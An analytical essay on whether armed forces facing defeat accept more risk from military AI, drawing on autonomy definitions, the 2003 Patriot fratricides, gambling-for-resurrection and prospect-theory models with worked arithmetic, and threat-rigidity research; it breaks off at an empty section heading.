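# Do Forces Facing Defeat Accept More Risk from Military AI?

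## What counts as accepting more risk from military AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work in war that once needed human judgment, such as sorting surveillance images, proposing targets, steering a drone after its radio link has failed, or choosing what to strike. Some of its mistakes will not show up on a test range, because no range reproduces an enemy who is trying to fool it. So an armed force has to decide how much testing is enough. A force that is losing a war, or fears that it will, might accept less testing than a less threatened force would. It might instead keep to the methods it already knows.

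The answer bears on when accidents are likely and on which rules will hold. If the prospect of defeat loosens standards, safeguards written in peacetime will be weakest when forces are fighting hardest. If it does not, secure states in a hurry deserve more of the worry. The United States is certainly in a hurry. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts to begin operating by October 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the team building it, Project Agincourt, takes its name from the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army beat the French with the longbow. It is an underdog's story, and an odd one for the Pentagon to tell about itself. (France, as Vincent notes, went on to win the war.)

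### From decision support to autonomous weapons

Military AI ranges from decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions and leave the decision to a person, to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The main American rulebook, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the looser terms of public debate, in which the human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop"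 with a fully autonomous one.

A weapon's place on this range depends as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can find and track targets and fly the whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to strike. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. A force can therefore move towards autonomy by changing its orders, without buying anything, so Ukraine's rule on human approval is as good a sign of how much risk it accepts as its purchases are.

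The boundary at the other end is no clearer. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike without an operator intervening, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. On that view, a force could acquire an autonomous weapon by changing the software in a command post, without changing any of its munitions.

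Strictly, having a human in the loop means that a person must approve each attack before it happens. American policy contains no such general rule, though officials sometimes talk as if it did. One told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this can mean judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of each shot.

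Human approval can catch a mistake before it kills someone, if the person has time to look and is willing to disagree with the machine. People are often unwilling because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or other evidence should overrule it. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) thinks this bias means that the human in the loop gives a false sense of security. An experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, supports the worry. People doing a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully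 accurate instruments contradicted it.

Removing the human does not always add risk. Kahn points to the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The degree of autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. Assessing risk also requires knowing the weaknesses of both the machine and the person it replaced.

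### How systems fail, and who pays

Reliability risk is the chance that a system fails or acts against its users' intent, multiplied by the harm that results. A rare error can therefore carry more risk than a common one if it does enough harm. The definition covers several kinds of harm, which affect different people.

The plainest risk is that the system does not work. Jamming can cut a drone's link and make it crash, or an interceptor can miss. The force that relied on it then loses equipment and the soldiers the system was supposed to protect. A system can also hit friendly troops, which again harms the force or its allies. When it hits civilians, the harm falls on people outside the force, often on the enemy's side, who have no say in what the force buys. Escalation spreads the harm furthest, because a false warning or an unintended strike can start or widen a war and harm whole populations,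 including those of countries that never used the system.

Militaries have an incentive to avoid unsafe AI, and it is strongest for failures that kill their own people. Horowitz observes that "militaries want their systems to work", and that a system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. This common reassurance is weaker when the failure harms others. A munition that strikes a farmer's truck instead of an army truck has also failed, but it kills nobody in the unit that launched it. The laws of war and conscience may still give a commander strong reasons to avoid that death, but self-preservation does not, so a force will probably accept risk to others more readily than risk to itself.

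Autonomy can also shift danger from one group to another. Bondar and Mande recall that when Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. If it were also more likely to bomb the wrong building, the force would have reduced the risk to its own personnel but increased it for people on the ground. Whether total risk had gone up would depend on how one counted the risk to each group.

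The amount of error commanders will tolerate also varies by mission. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, notes that most commanders accept some error as part of fighting, though their tolerance may differ for a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He also repeats a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the American missile-defence programme. Parnas held that the software would have to rely on guesses about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions before its first use. Every military system is partly unproven when it first faces an enemy, but "immature" systems are those that a force fields before testing has shown how often and in what way they fail.

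### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented case of such a failure involves Patriot, an American air-defence system much older than today's AI. It tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classes as threats, in either a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked with Patriot from the late 1970s, describes it in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017) as one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, one aircraft had registered as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and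 fired on it.

Several failures combined. The electronic system that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very badly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Communications were poor enough to leave a battery "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach was sensible for a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. An error rate of one in a million, for example, would produce two errors in two million observations.

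Training had also narrowed the crews' skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles for the decay of the skills operators needed to track everything else in the air. Horowitz treats the shootings as an example of automation bias, which is fair but incomplete. The Army had taught the crews to trust the system, and even with better judgment they would have had little reliable information to act on when the identification signal was wrong and the battery was cut off.

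Patriot also did its main job. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and called the missile defence a substantial success. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of engagements in the same weeks, and called that unacceptable. These assessments are compatible because a system can intercept missiles very reliably and still endanger friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so friendly fire accounted for two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent.

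An accident in the field, even a bad one, does not prove that a force has become more willing to take risks. In this case, the coalition was winning easily. It put its own pilots at serious risk because it had prepared for a different threat and had left a known fault unrepaired for years. The board was puzzled that there had never been the resolve to fix it. Nobody seems to have weighed the danger and chosen to accept it.

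### Four kinds of strategic pressure

"Under pressure" is as vague as "more risk". It can mean that a state is losing a war, fears losing one, doubts its nuclear deterrent, or is falling behind a rival's technology. These conditions often occur together, but not always. The United States lost its war in Afghanistan despite being far ahead of the Taliban in technology. A state at peace can fear losing a future war. A nuclear power with a weak conventional army can still trust its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

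Technological rivalry can put pressure on a state that is in no military trouble. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Bondar and Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from each engagement in Ukraine. Their argument is about the rate of learning, so it would also apply to a country that had not lost a battle in decades.

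The situations also differ in how much time they leave for testing. An army whose front is giving way may have days to decide whether to switch on an untested function. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead usually has months or years, enough to test properly. Skipping the tests therefore shows something about the state's priorities, whereas the army may have had little choice. Evidence about one of these situations does not necessarily apply to another.

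### Three claims that look alike

Suppose a drone's software picks the wrong vehicle once in fifty attacks. While radio links hold, pilots can do the same job remotely, and the force leaves the software off. Then the enemy starts jamming, most piloted drones crash, and the force turns the software on because it has no other way to hit anything. The force may be as averse to hitting the wrong vehicle as it was before, but the software is now more useful than when pilots could do the job. An outsider who sees an army in trouble using an unreliable weapon would still conclude that desperation has made it reckless.

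A crude inequality separates three reasons a threatened force might adopt more AI. Let G be the military gain from a system, R its reliability risk, and k the weight the force gives each unit of risk. The force fields the system when G is greater than k × R. A threatened force may tolerate more risk for the same gain, which means k falls. It may have more to gain at the same risk, as in the jamming example, which means G rises and k stays the same. Or it may adopt more AI without taking more risk, because the new systems are well tested, do harmless work such as scheduling repairs, or replace people who made more mistakes.

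| Claim | What changes | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| More tolerance for risk | k falls | With the same system, mission and expected gain, the threatened force accepts a higher failure rate than the secure one |
| More to gain | G rises | Standards loosen only where the system has become more useful, and a secure force facing the same jamming does the same |
| More AI, no more risk | Use rises, total risk does not | Purchases grow while testing, approval rules and total expected harm stay where they were or improve |

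Counting drones or contracts cannot distinguish between the three claims, because the count would rise if any of them were true. Comparing forces with the same equipment, or the same force as its fortunes change, works better. If the front stabilises but the jamming continues, a force that had become more tolerant of risk should tighten its rules again, while one that had loosened them for the benefits of AI should keep them as they are.

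Official records give a little evidence of whether a force has accepted more risk. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. A waiver would show that a system had skipped a review but not why, because an urgent need could reflect a larger gain from using the system at least as well as a greater willingness to take risks. A force can also change its standard without a waiver. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and what counts as acceptable can change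 while the wording stays the same.

The inequality assumes that the force knows R, and often it does not. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which users first overrate a new technology, then trust it too little after disappointments, and only later judge it correctly. A force in the first stage runs more risk than it believes, and its k may be ordinary. The failure rate its commanders expected at the time, as shown by test reports or internal objections, is therefore better evidence of willingness to accept risk than the failure rate that emerged afterwards.

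One view is that a losing force will gamble on unproven systems because caution would only delay its defeat. Another is that danger makes armed forces cautious, since organisations under threat narrow their attention and fall back on familiar routines. A third is that defeat matters less than rivalry, overcommitment and overconfidence, which can lead a secure force to field systems before they are ready.

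## The case that a losing force will gamble on unproven systems

Some people expect losing forces to take more chances with AI because a losing army has less to lose than a winning one if a weapon fails. It will probably be defeated with or without the weapon. Suppose a general has a half-tested targeting system and a front that is about to collapse. On this view, holding the system back makes defeat more certain and gains very little safety. Germany's rockets and Japan's suicide aircraft, from the last year of the Second World War, are familiar examples of losing forces turning to risky weapons.

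The argument has a strategic form, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection, and a psychological form, which comes from prospect theory. Both predict much the same behaviour, but only the psychological form depends on people feeling differently about risk when they are losing.

### Gambling for resurrection

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet with poor odds because the likely alternative is defeat anyway. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace it to the relationship between a head of government and a public that usually knows far less about a foreign conflict. Voters cannot tell whether starting a war was sensible, so they have to judge by how it turned out. Removing leaders who lose discourages reckless wars, though it sometimes also removes a leader who made the best possible decision. But once a war is going badly,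 the same rule means that stopping would end the leader's career, so the leader continues a war that a well-informed public would end.

The leader need not enjoy risk for this to happen. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows this with a model in which nobody has private information either. The war's outcome is a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better for the leader's country. To stay in office, the leader needs the support of more than half of the "selectorate", the people whose backing decides who governs. Each of them is more likely to support the leader if the war turns out better. The leader cares only about staying in office, so a war that can end in many ways has only two possible results for the leader, keeping office or losing it.

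In the model, a leader's chance of staying in office is roughly Φ[√n(s − ½)], where n is the size of the selectorate, s is the probability that each member supports the leader, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the outcome of the war. On the lower part of the curve, the leader is already almost certain to lose office, so a slightly worse outcome hardly matters, but a slightly better one might save the job.

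With a selectorate of 200, the size Goemans and Fey use to draw their curves, and s equal to the outcome of the war, the formula gives a leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. A gamble that ends at 0.5 or 0.3 with equal probability would leave the country's average outcome unchanged but raise the leader's chance of staying in office to about 25 per cent. For a leader heading for 0.6, a gamble of the same size, ending at 0.7 or 0.5, would cut that chance from about 92 per cent to 75. Only the losing leader wants the gamble, even though both have the same ambition and attitude to risk.

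Goemans and Fey say that using a new weapon is one way to take such a gamble. They distinguish between known trade-offs, such as stripping one part of the front to attack on another, and trying something new, such as firing gas shells at sea. Staff officers can use well-known models to estimate the danger of a thinly held front. Using an immature system is the second kind of gamble, because nobody yet knows how often the system will fail.

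Their main historical case is less helpful on this point. In January 1917 Germany decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. Goemans and Fey argue that its leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they went ahead even though they expected this to bring the United States into the war. The Germans knew what their submarines could do, and were gambling on the timing and weight of the American response. The case is evidence that leaders short of options will accept an enormous political risk, but not that they will trust a machine that may not work.

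The enemy also has some influence over how much the losing side gambles. In the model, the stronger side can sometimes prevent a gamble by offering better terms than the military situation alone would justify. In the last months of 1916, British leaders understood the danger from submarines but still would not offer Germany terms that might have removed its need to use them.

### A worked example

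Simple arithmetic shows how being close to defeat changes the value of an unreliable system. Suppose a system works with probability q. It raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points if it works and lowers it by 30 if it fails, but the chance cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. A force that cares only about its average chance of winning should field the system when doing so raises that average.

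If a force has a 10 per cent chance of winning, using the system raises that chance to 40 per cent if it works and cuts it to zero if it fails. Failure takes away only 10 points because that is all the force had. If q is the probability that the system works, the force's average chance of winning with it is 40q per cent, which is higher than 10 per cent when q is above 25 per cent.

If a force has a 50 per cent chance of winning, fielding the system raises that chance to 80 per cent if the system works and lowers it to 20 per cent if it fails. The force should field the system if 80q + 20(1 − q) > 50, where q is the probability that the system works. This simplifies to 60q > 30, so q must be above 50 per cent.

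A force with a 90 per cent chance of winning gains only 10 points if the system works, but drops to 60 per cent if it fails. If q is the probability that the system works, using it improves the force's chances only when 100q + 60(1 − q) > 90. This simplifies to 40q > 30, so q must be above 75 per cent.

All three forces have the same attitude to risk, but a system that works 40 per cent of the time is a good choice only for the losing force. It raises that force's chance of victory from 10 to 16 per cent, but would cut the evenly matched force's chance from 50 to 44 and the leading force's from 90 to 76. In the inequality G > k × R, k is the same for the losing army as for the others, though an observer might well call the army reckless for fielding a system that fails more often than it works. The part of R that counts lost chances of victory is smaller for the losing army because it has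 less to lose when the system fails. The side that is behind in a technology race may face similar arithmetic without having lost a battle.

So far, a failure has only reduced the force's chances of victory. Failures can also kill civilians or friendly troops and drive away allies. Suppose that every failure causes these harms, and that together they equal a tenth of the value of a victory, or 10 points.

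For the losing force, the condition becomes 40q − 10(1 − q) > 10, which simplifies to 50q > 20, so the threshold is 40 per cent. For the evenly matched force, it is 80q + 10(1 − q) > 50, which simplifies to 70q > 40, so the threshold is about 57 per cent. For the leading force, it is 100q + 50(1 − q) > 90, which simplifies to 50q > 40, so the threshold is 80 per cent.

| Chance of winning without the system | If it works | If it fails | Must work more often than | With the added cost of failure |
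|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | about 57% |
| 90% | 100% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

The added cost raises the losing force's threshold by 15 percentage points, the evenly matched force's by about 7 and the leading force's by 5. The cost matters most to the losing force because that force had little else to lose. With larger costs, the difference between losing and evenly matched forces almost disappears. If a failure did as much harm as a victory would do good, the threshold would be about 79 per cent for the losing force, 81 per cent for the evenly matched force and 93 per cent for the leading force.

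The strength of the argument therefore depends on which harms a force counts. A force that does not count enemy civilian deaths will apply the 25 per cent threshold to a system whose failures kill only enemy civilians. If the failures would kill the force's own infantry, the force has reason to be much stricter, even when it is losing.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's psychological account of how people choose between risky options, gives a reason to think that k itself falls. People judge an option by how much they would gain or lose from some reference point, usually the status quo, and they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) describes two kinds of choice in which people consistently seek risk. People often prefer a small chance of a large prize to receiving its average value for certain. They also tend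 to gamble when they must choose between a sure loss and a substantial chance of a larger one. An untested weapon could appeal to a losing army for both reasons.

Suppose a commander can either abandon 100 vehicles or try to save them with an untested system. If the system works, the commander saves them all, but if it fails, the enemy destroys 200. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average loss is 100 vehicles either way, so a commander who cared only about averages would have no preference.

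Suppose that the pain of a loss grows with its square root, so each additional vehicle lost hurts less than the one before. Losing 100 vehicles then causes 10 units of pain, and losing 200 causes about 14. An even chance of losing 200 averages about 7 units, so the commander prefers it to a certain loss of 100. The commander prefers the gamble until the chance of failure passes 71 per cent, when the average loss is about 141 vehicles. The square root is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out the theory's separate account of how people misjudge probabilities. The losing force in the earlier example gambled because it had little more to lose, whereas this commander could lose a good deal more and gambles because of a changed attitude to risk.

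Political scientists such as Jack Levy brought the theory into international relations. In *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, McDermott (1998) sums up its prediction about losses with the adage "desperate people do desperate things" and applies it to President Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. By April 1980, Iranian militants had held 53 Americans for more than five months, negotiations had collapsed, and Carter had slipped behind Ronald Reagan in the polls. His advisers considered five options and largely agreed on their order of risk, from lowest to highest: doing nothing, imposing sanctions, attempting a rescue, mining Iran's harbours and launching an all-out attack.

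Carter chose the rescue, which was riskier than waiting but less risky than mining or an all-out attack. None of the other options would have brought the hostages home. Only the rescue offered a direct way back to the position before the crisis, which Carter still treated as his reference point. The mission failed because so many helicopters malfunctioned. Eight American servicemen died, and the rescuers freed nobody. Two of Carter's officials, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Gary Sick, still thought the plan would probably have worked with more reliable helicopters.

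The case fits prospect theory, but it fits gambling for resurrection just as well. Much of McDermott's evidence that Carter saw himself as losing consists of polls, primary elections and votes in Congress. A leader with a constant taste for risk who cared only about staying in office would have watched the same figures and might have made the same choice. McDermott also picked her four presidential decisions partly because other theories explained them poorly, so they illustrate prospect theory better than they test it.

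Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, faced the same crisis but thought the rescue too dangerous and resigned over it. He argued that even a successful raid would probably kill some of the hostages, and that Iran could seize more Americans. McDermott attributes the disagreement to how differently Carter's advisers framed the situation, but she grants that prospect theory does little to explain where such frames come from. That makes it hard to predict which official in a losing government will want to gamble.

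Being in a position of loss is also different from losing a war. McDermott expects people to adjust their reference point to a new status quo over time, though more slowly after losses than after gains. An army that lost a province last month may take great risks to recover it. Five years later, its commanders may see the new front line as normal and focus on not losing more. The leaders of a state that is winning can also feel that they are losing if they expected to win faster.

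The theory also gives a reason to expect caution with new weapons. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they usually prefer the status quo, and a drawback reduces an option's appeal more than an advantage increases it. A frightened commander may therefore judge a system that has hit friendly troops in a trial more harshly than its average results warrant.

Most of the evidence for prospect theory comes from people who are not military leaders. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* reports an experiment with senior political and military leaders attending a programme at Harvard, and with a comparison group of similar age and background. Fear of losing status made people more likely to "throw good money after bad", but power reduced this effect. Those who decide on weapons may therefore be less vulnerable to it than the average volunteer. Throwing good money after bad also differs from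 gambling on something new, since it might lead a force either to persist with a failing AI programme or to keep buying its usual tanks.

### Too little time and too few people

A losing force may also be defeated before it can finish testing. Leaving aside the added cost of failure, if the force with a 10 per cent chance of victory fields a system that works 40 per cent of the time today, its chance of winning rises to 16 per cent. If six months of tests and repairs would make the system work 80 per cent of the time, waiting would give a 32 per cent chance, provided that the army is still fighting and success would still help as much. So the force should wait only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of lasting six months. A secure force preparing for a raid it could not postpone would reason in the same way.

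A short deadline does not justify skipping all testing, however. A system that fails half the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing five independent trials in a row, and even a retreating army can often find a day for five trials. If the trials are at all realistic, they will expose common failures. In a day, the army cannot find rare failures, such as an error that occurs once in a million observations, or foresee what the enemy will do to confuse the system. Lack of time is therefore a good reason for fielding a system with unknown rare faults, but a much weaker reason for fielding one that might fail half the time.

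The deadline also limits which systems a losing force can gamble on. A force with three months left has no time to design a new aircraft, build it in numbers and train crews for it, even if it skips testing. Software can be fielded faster, because engineers can send an update to drones already at the front and a commander can switch on an existing function by changing an order. AI may therefore remain available to a losing force when most other new weapons would arrive too late.

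Scarcity works differently. Suppose an army has 100 drones. A human pilot hits the intended target six times in ten, and the drone's software three times in ten. With 100 pilots, the army leaves the software off and expects 60 hits. With only 20 pilots, it expects 12 hits, and the other 80 drones contribute none. Turning on the software for those 80 adds 24 hits and triples the total. As with the jammed drones, G has risen while k has stayed the same. But if the software also picks the wrong vehicle once in fifty flights, the extra 80 flights will cause one or two wrong strikes.

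A shortage of soldiers can also make a force more careful. An army with one air-defence battery left cannot risk using software that might disable it, and an army short of infantry has more reason than most to avoid killing its own troops. Scarcity therefore favours unproven systems that are cheap and do work nobody else is available to do, but it is a reason to avoid those that put the last good equipment at risk.

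### Defeat has degrees

The result of the worked example depends on treating defeat as a floor, below which no outcome can fall. The losing force accepts a system that works barely more than a quarter of the time because the floor prevents 20 of the 30 points of loss that a failure would otherwise cause. Real defeats usually differ in severity. A beaten state may lose a border district or its independence. Its army may withdraw in good order, leaving the government something to bargain with, or the enemy may surround and destroy it.

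An unreliable system can make a defeat worse. If command software fails during a retreat, divisions that would have escaped may be trapped. If an autonomous weapon strikes an ally's troops, the ally may withdraw before the peace talks begin. Suppose a failure makes the eventual defeat worse by a fifth of the value of victory. The condition for the losing force becomes 40q − 20(1 − q) > 10, which gives 60q > 30 and a threshold of 50 per cent. That is twice the original threshold and the same as the evenly matched force's threshold when failure did no added harm.

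Germany's leaders were mistaken if they thought in January 1917 that they had nothing left to lose. Their army still stood on foreign soil, and the submarine campaign helped bring in the United States, whose troops and money contributed to Germany's defeat in 1918. It is less clear whether Germany could have had a tolerable peace instead, given Britain's attitude.

Some states do have little more to lose. A people who expect the victor to kill or expel them whatever they do cannot make their defeat much worse, so the original threshold applies to them almost unchanged. A nuclear power that doubts its ability to retaliate may believe it faces a similar choice. In most wars, though, a losing side can still lose more, so its commanders have reason to care how often a new system fails.

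### Leaders with less to lose than their states

The best reply is that leaders may face a floor even when their countries do not. The model by Goemans and Fey already includes this difference, since the country's fortunes vary smoothly and only the leader's are all or nothing. In the earlier example, the leader's war is heading for 0.4. Suppose a new system would bring the outcome to 0.5 if it worked and to 0.3 if it failed. The country benefits on average only if the system works more than half the time, but the leader benefits whenever it works more than about 15 per cent of the time. A purely self-interested leader would therefore field a system that failed four times in five, even though this would leave the country worse off on average.

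Leaders' temptation to gamble depends on what will happen to them if they lose. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that democratic governments tend to withdraw quickly from wars they are not winning to placate the public, and that dictators do the same to avoid being overthrown by enemies at home. He argues that the regimes that gamble are mixed ones, in which several groups compete for power while much of the population has no access to it. Their leaders can expect exile, prison or death after a moderate defeat as well as after a disastrous one, so they gain little by settling for moderate terms. If this is right, losing alone is a poor predictor of whether a government will gamble.

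A leader's responsibility for the war may also affect how much risk a force accepts. Prorok argues that leaders are more likely to suffer for a failing war if their supporters and opponents blame them for it, which gives them a stronger incentive to fight on. Their wars should end more often in total defeat or major victory, which is consistent with taking large gambles. A successor who did not start the war can end it more easily. A change of leader could therefore help test whether this applies to AI. If rules on unproven systems tighten under a new leader while the front stays where it was, the old leader's position was probably part of the reason the rules were loose.

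The reply applies only to systems that might plausibly turn a war, or to a large number of small ones adopted together. A leader in serious trouble needs a gamble large enough to change the war's result, and most military AI does not offer one. In the same model, a leader heading for an outcome of 0.2 who takes an even gamble between 0.3 and 0.1 still has only about one chance in a thousand of staying in office. Better image-sorting software will not save that leader, who would do better to look for a new ally or try a surprise offensive.

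Leaders also rarely decide alone whether a weapon is ready. Engineers, procurement officials and generals have a say, and many of them can expect to keep their careers, or at least their lives, after a defeat that ruins the president. Some will want to preserve the army for whatever comes next. They may obstruct a leader's gamble in the way that Vance tried to stop Carter's. (Carter made the final decision on the rescue at a meeting held while Vance was on holiday.)

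A platoon that the enemy is about to overrun has almost nothing to lose by switching on an untested autonomous mode, because its members may be killed or captured even if their country wins the war. Where the rules leave that decision to the unit, a platoon in a winning army can have the same reason to gamble as a losing force, for as long as the local emergency lasts.

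## The case that danger makes forces cautious

A platoon facing capture may not think of gambling on an untested autonomous mode, because people in danger tend to do what they have practised most. Armies also have reason to be careful when they are weak, since they have fewer shells to waste and fewer soldiers to lose by mistake. On this view, forces in danger set their experiments aside, and secure forces with money and time to spare do most of the experimenting. The psychological argument comes from research on organisations, mostly businesses, and the military argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

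### Threat rigidity

In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) introduced the theory of threat rigidity to explain why organisations in danger fall back on familiar routines. They proposed that people, groups and organisations all respond to a threat to their vital interests by taking in less information and concentrating control in fewer hands. Both changes push them towards the response they have learned best.

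A frightened person sees what they expected to see, concentrates on the most obvious signals and may ignore warnings. Members of a threatened group rally behind their leader and press each other to agree, so they give unusual ideas less consideration. In an organisation under threat, messages overload the usual channels, senior people make decisions they would normally delegate, and procedures become more formal. Managers also cut costs, and an experimental programme that has not yet produced results is easy to cut.

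In an army that is losing ground, headquarters might hear less about a promising new drone, pass the decision to a general with no time to consider it, and spend the money on shells. The force would look cautious to an outsider, even though nobody in it had compared G with k × R or judged the drone too risky.

Staw and colleagues based their theory on existing research rather than their own experiments. They drew on laboratory studies of stress in individuals, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, on research into conformity in groups, and on studies of organisations in crisis. They admitted that these fields used overlapping but not identical ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The theory still became popular. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work on it and found that researchers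 had often strayed from its assumptions and still needed to clarify which threats produce rigidity. In work closer to weapons development, Asija and Ringov found in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism* that firms in danger of losing knowledge could become less dynamic in their research, though that danger is very different from the one an army faces under fire.

Staw and colleagues predicted that a group closes ranks only if it blames an outside threat and expects to overcome it. If its members expect to lose, or blame their own failings, the theory predicts that cohesion falls, leaders lose influence, dissent appears and control loosens. So an army that fears defeat but thinks it can hold should be rigid, while one that is sure it is beaten may be willing to try almost anything, if it is still organised enough to do so.

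The familiar response is not always safe. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust a largely automatic procedure, and threat rigidity would have made frightened crews cling to it. Threat rigidity therefore keeps out immature systems only while they are unfamiliar. Once soldiers have trained with targeting software for years, it becomes the routine they fall back on, and danger may make them slower to switch it off.

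### A target and a survival point

Prospect theory suggests that people who are doing badly take more risk, while threat rigidity suggests that they take less. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) found only six studies in which performance below target had affected how much risk firms took. Four pointed to more risk and two to less. In one of those two, *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, Wiseman and Bromiley found, contrary to their prediction, that declining firms took less risk as their performance fell.

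March and Shapira offered a way to reconcile the two ideas. Their earlier work had found that managers pay little attention to probabilities and a great deal to critical targets, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. In their model, decision-makers switch their attention between a target and a survival point, below which the organisation fails, so two organisations in the same position can behave in opposite ways. Decision-makers who focus on the target see a shortfall as a gap to close and take more risk the further they fall below it, while those who focus on the survival point see each loss as a step towards extinction and take less risk the closer they get to it.

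Audia and Greve proposed that managers focus on their target or the point of collapse, whichever is nearer, so their attention switches halfway between the two. Suppose an army wants 100 combat-ready brigades and would collapse with fewer than 40. As it falls from 100 brigades to 70, its commanders become more willing to try new things. Below 70, they start to think about collapse, and each further loss makes them more careful. If a rich ally's help would let the army fight on with only 20 brigades, the turning point drops to 60. With 65 brigades, the army would then take chances it would have refused without the ally. Other rules for when attention switches are possible, so the halfway point is much less certain than the general pattern.

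Audia and Greve tested the idea on eleven Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. Expanding a shipyard was risky because demand swung widely and the firms could not easily sell the machinery or dismiss the workers. As performance fell further below target, small firms expanded less, while large firms either expanded more or did not react. This roughly fits the model, since large firms can survive more bad years. But expanding a yard mostly means doing more of something familiar, so the result is better evidence on whether a struggling army would order extra tanks than on whether it would trust new software.

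*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) describes an experiment, part-funded by the US Office of Naval Research, in which managers chose, for example, between a certain loss and an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing. Of 224 managers, 71 per cent preferred to take risks when facing losses. The researchers then told 75 of them that the worst outcome, a loss of 20 million dollars, might bankrupt their company. The number who avoided risk rose from 34 to 48, as 21 managers became cautious and seven switched the other way. Senior managers were more concerned about large losses than junior ones, and the difference was greater when ruin was possible. The choices were hypothetical, and 27 of the 75 still preferred to take risks.

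The managers could always avoid ruin by accepting a smaller, certain loss, an option that a losing army may not have. If commanders believe that their army will collapse whatever they do, they won't expect caution to save it, and gambling becomes attractive again. They may also give up, as hopeless laggards do in some models of technology races. The two arguments can therefore both be right about the same war. A force might take more risk after its first setbacks, less once it is in serious danger but could still save itself, and more again if it sees no way out.

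The change may not be so orderly. Boyle and Shapira, in *The liability of leading*, studied contestants in a tournament of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and found that those in the lead focused on their target, while those behind shifted their attention between the target and survival. If armies are similar, the losing side may swing between boldness and caution, and we could infer little about its attitude to risk from a single decision.

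### Effectiveness and control

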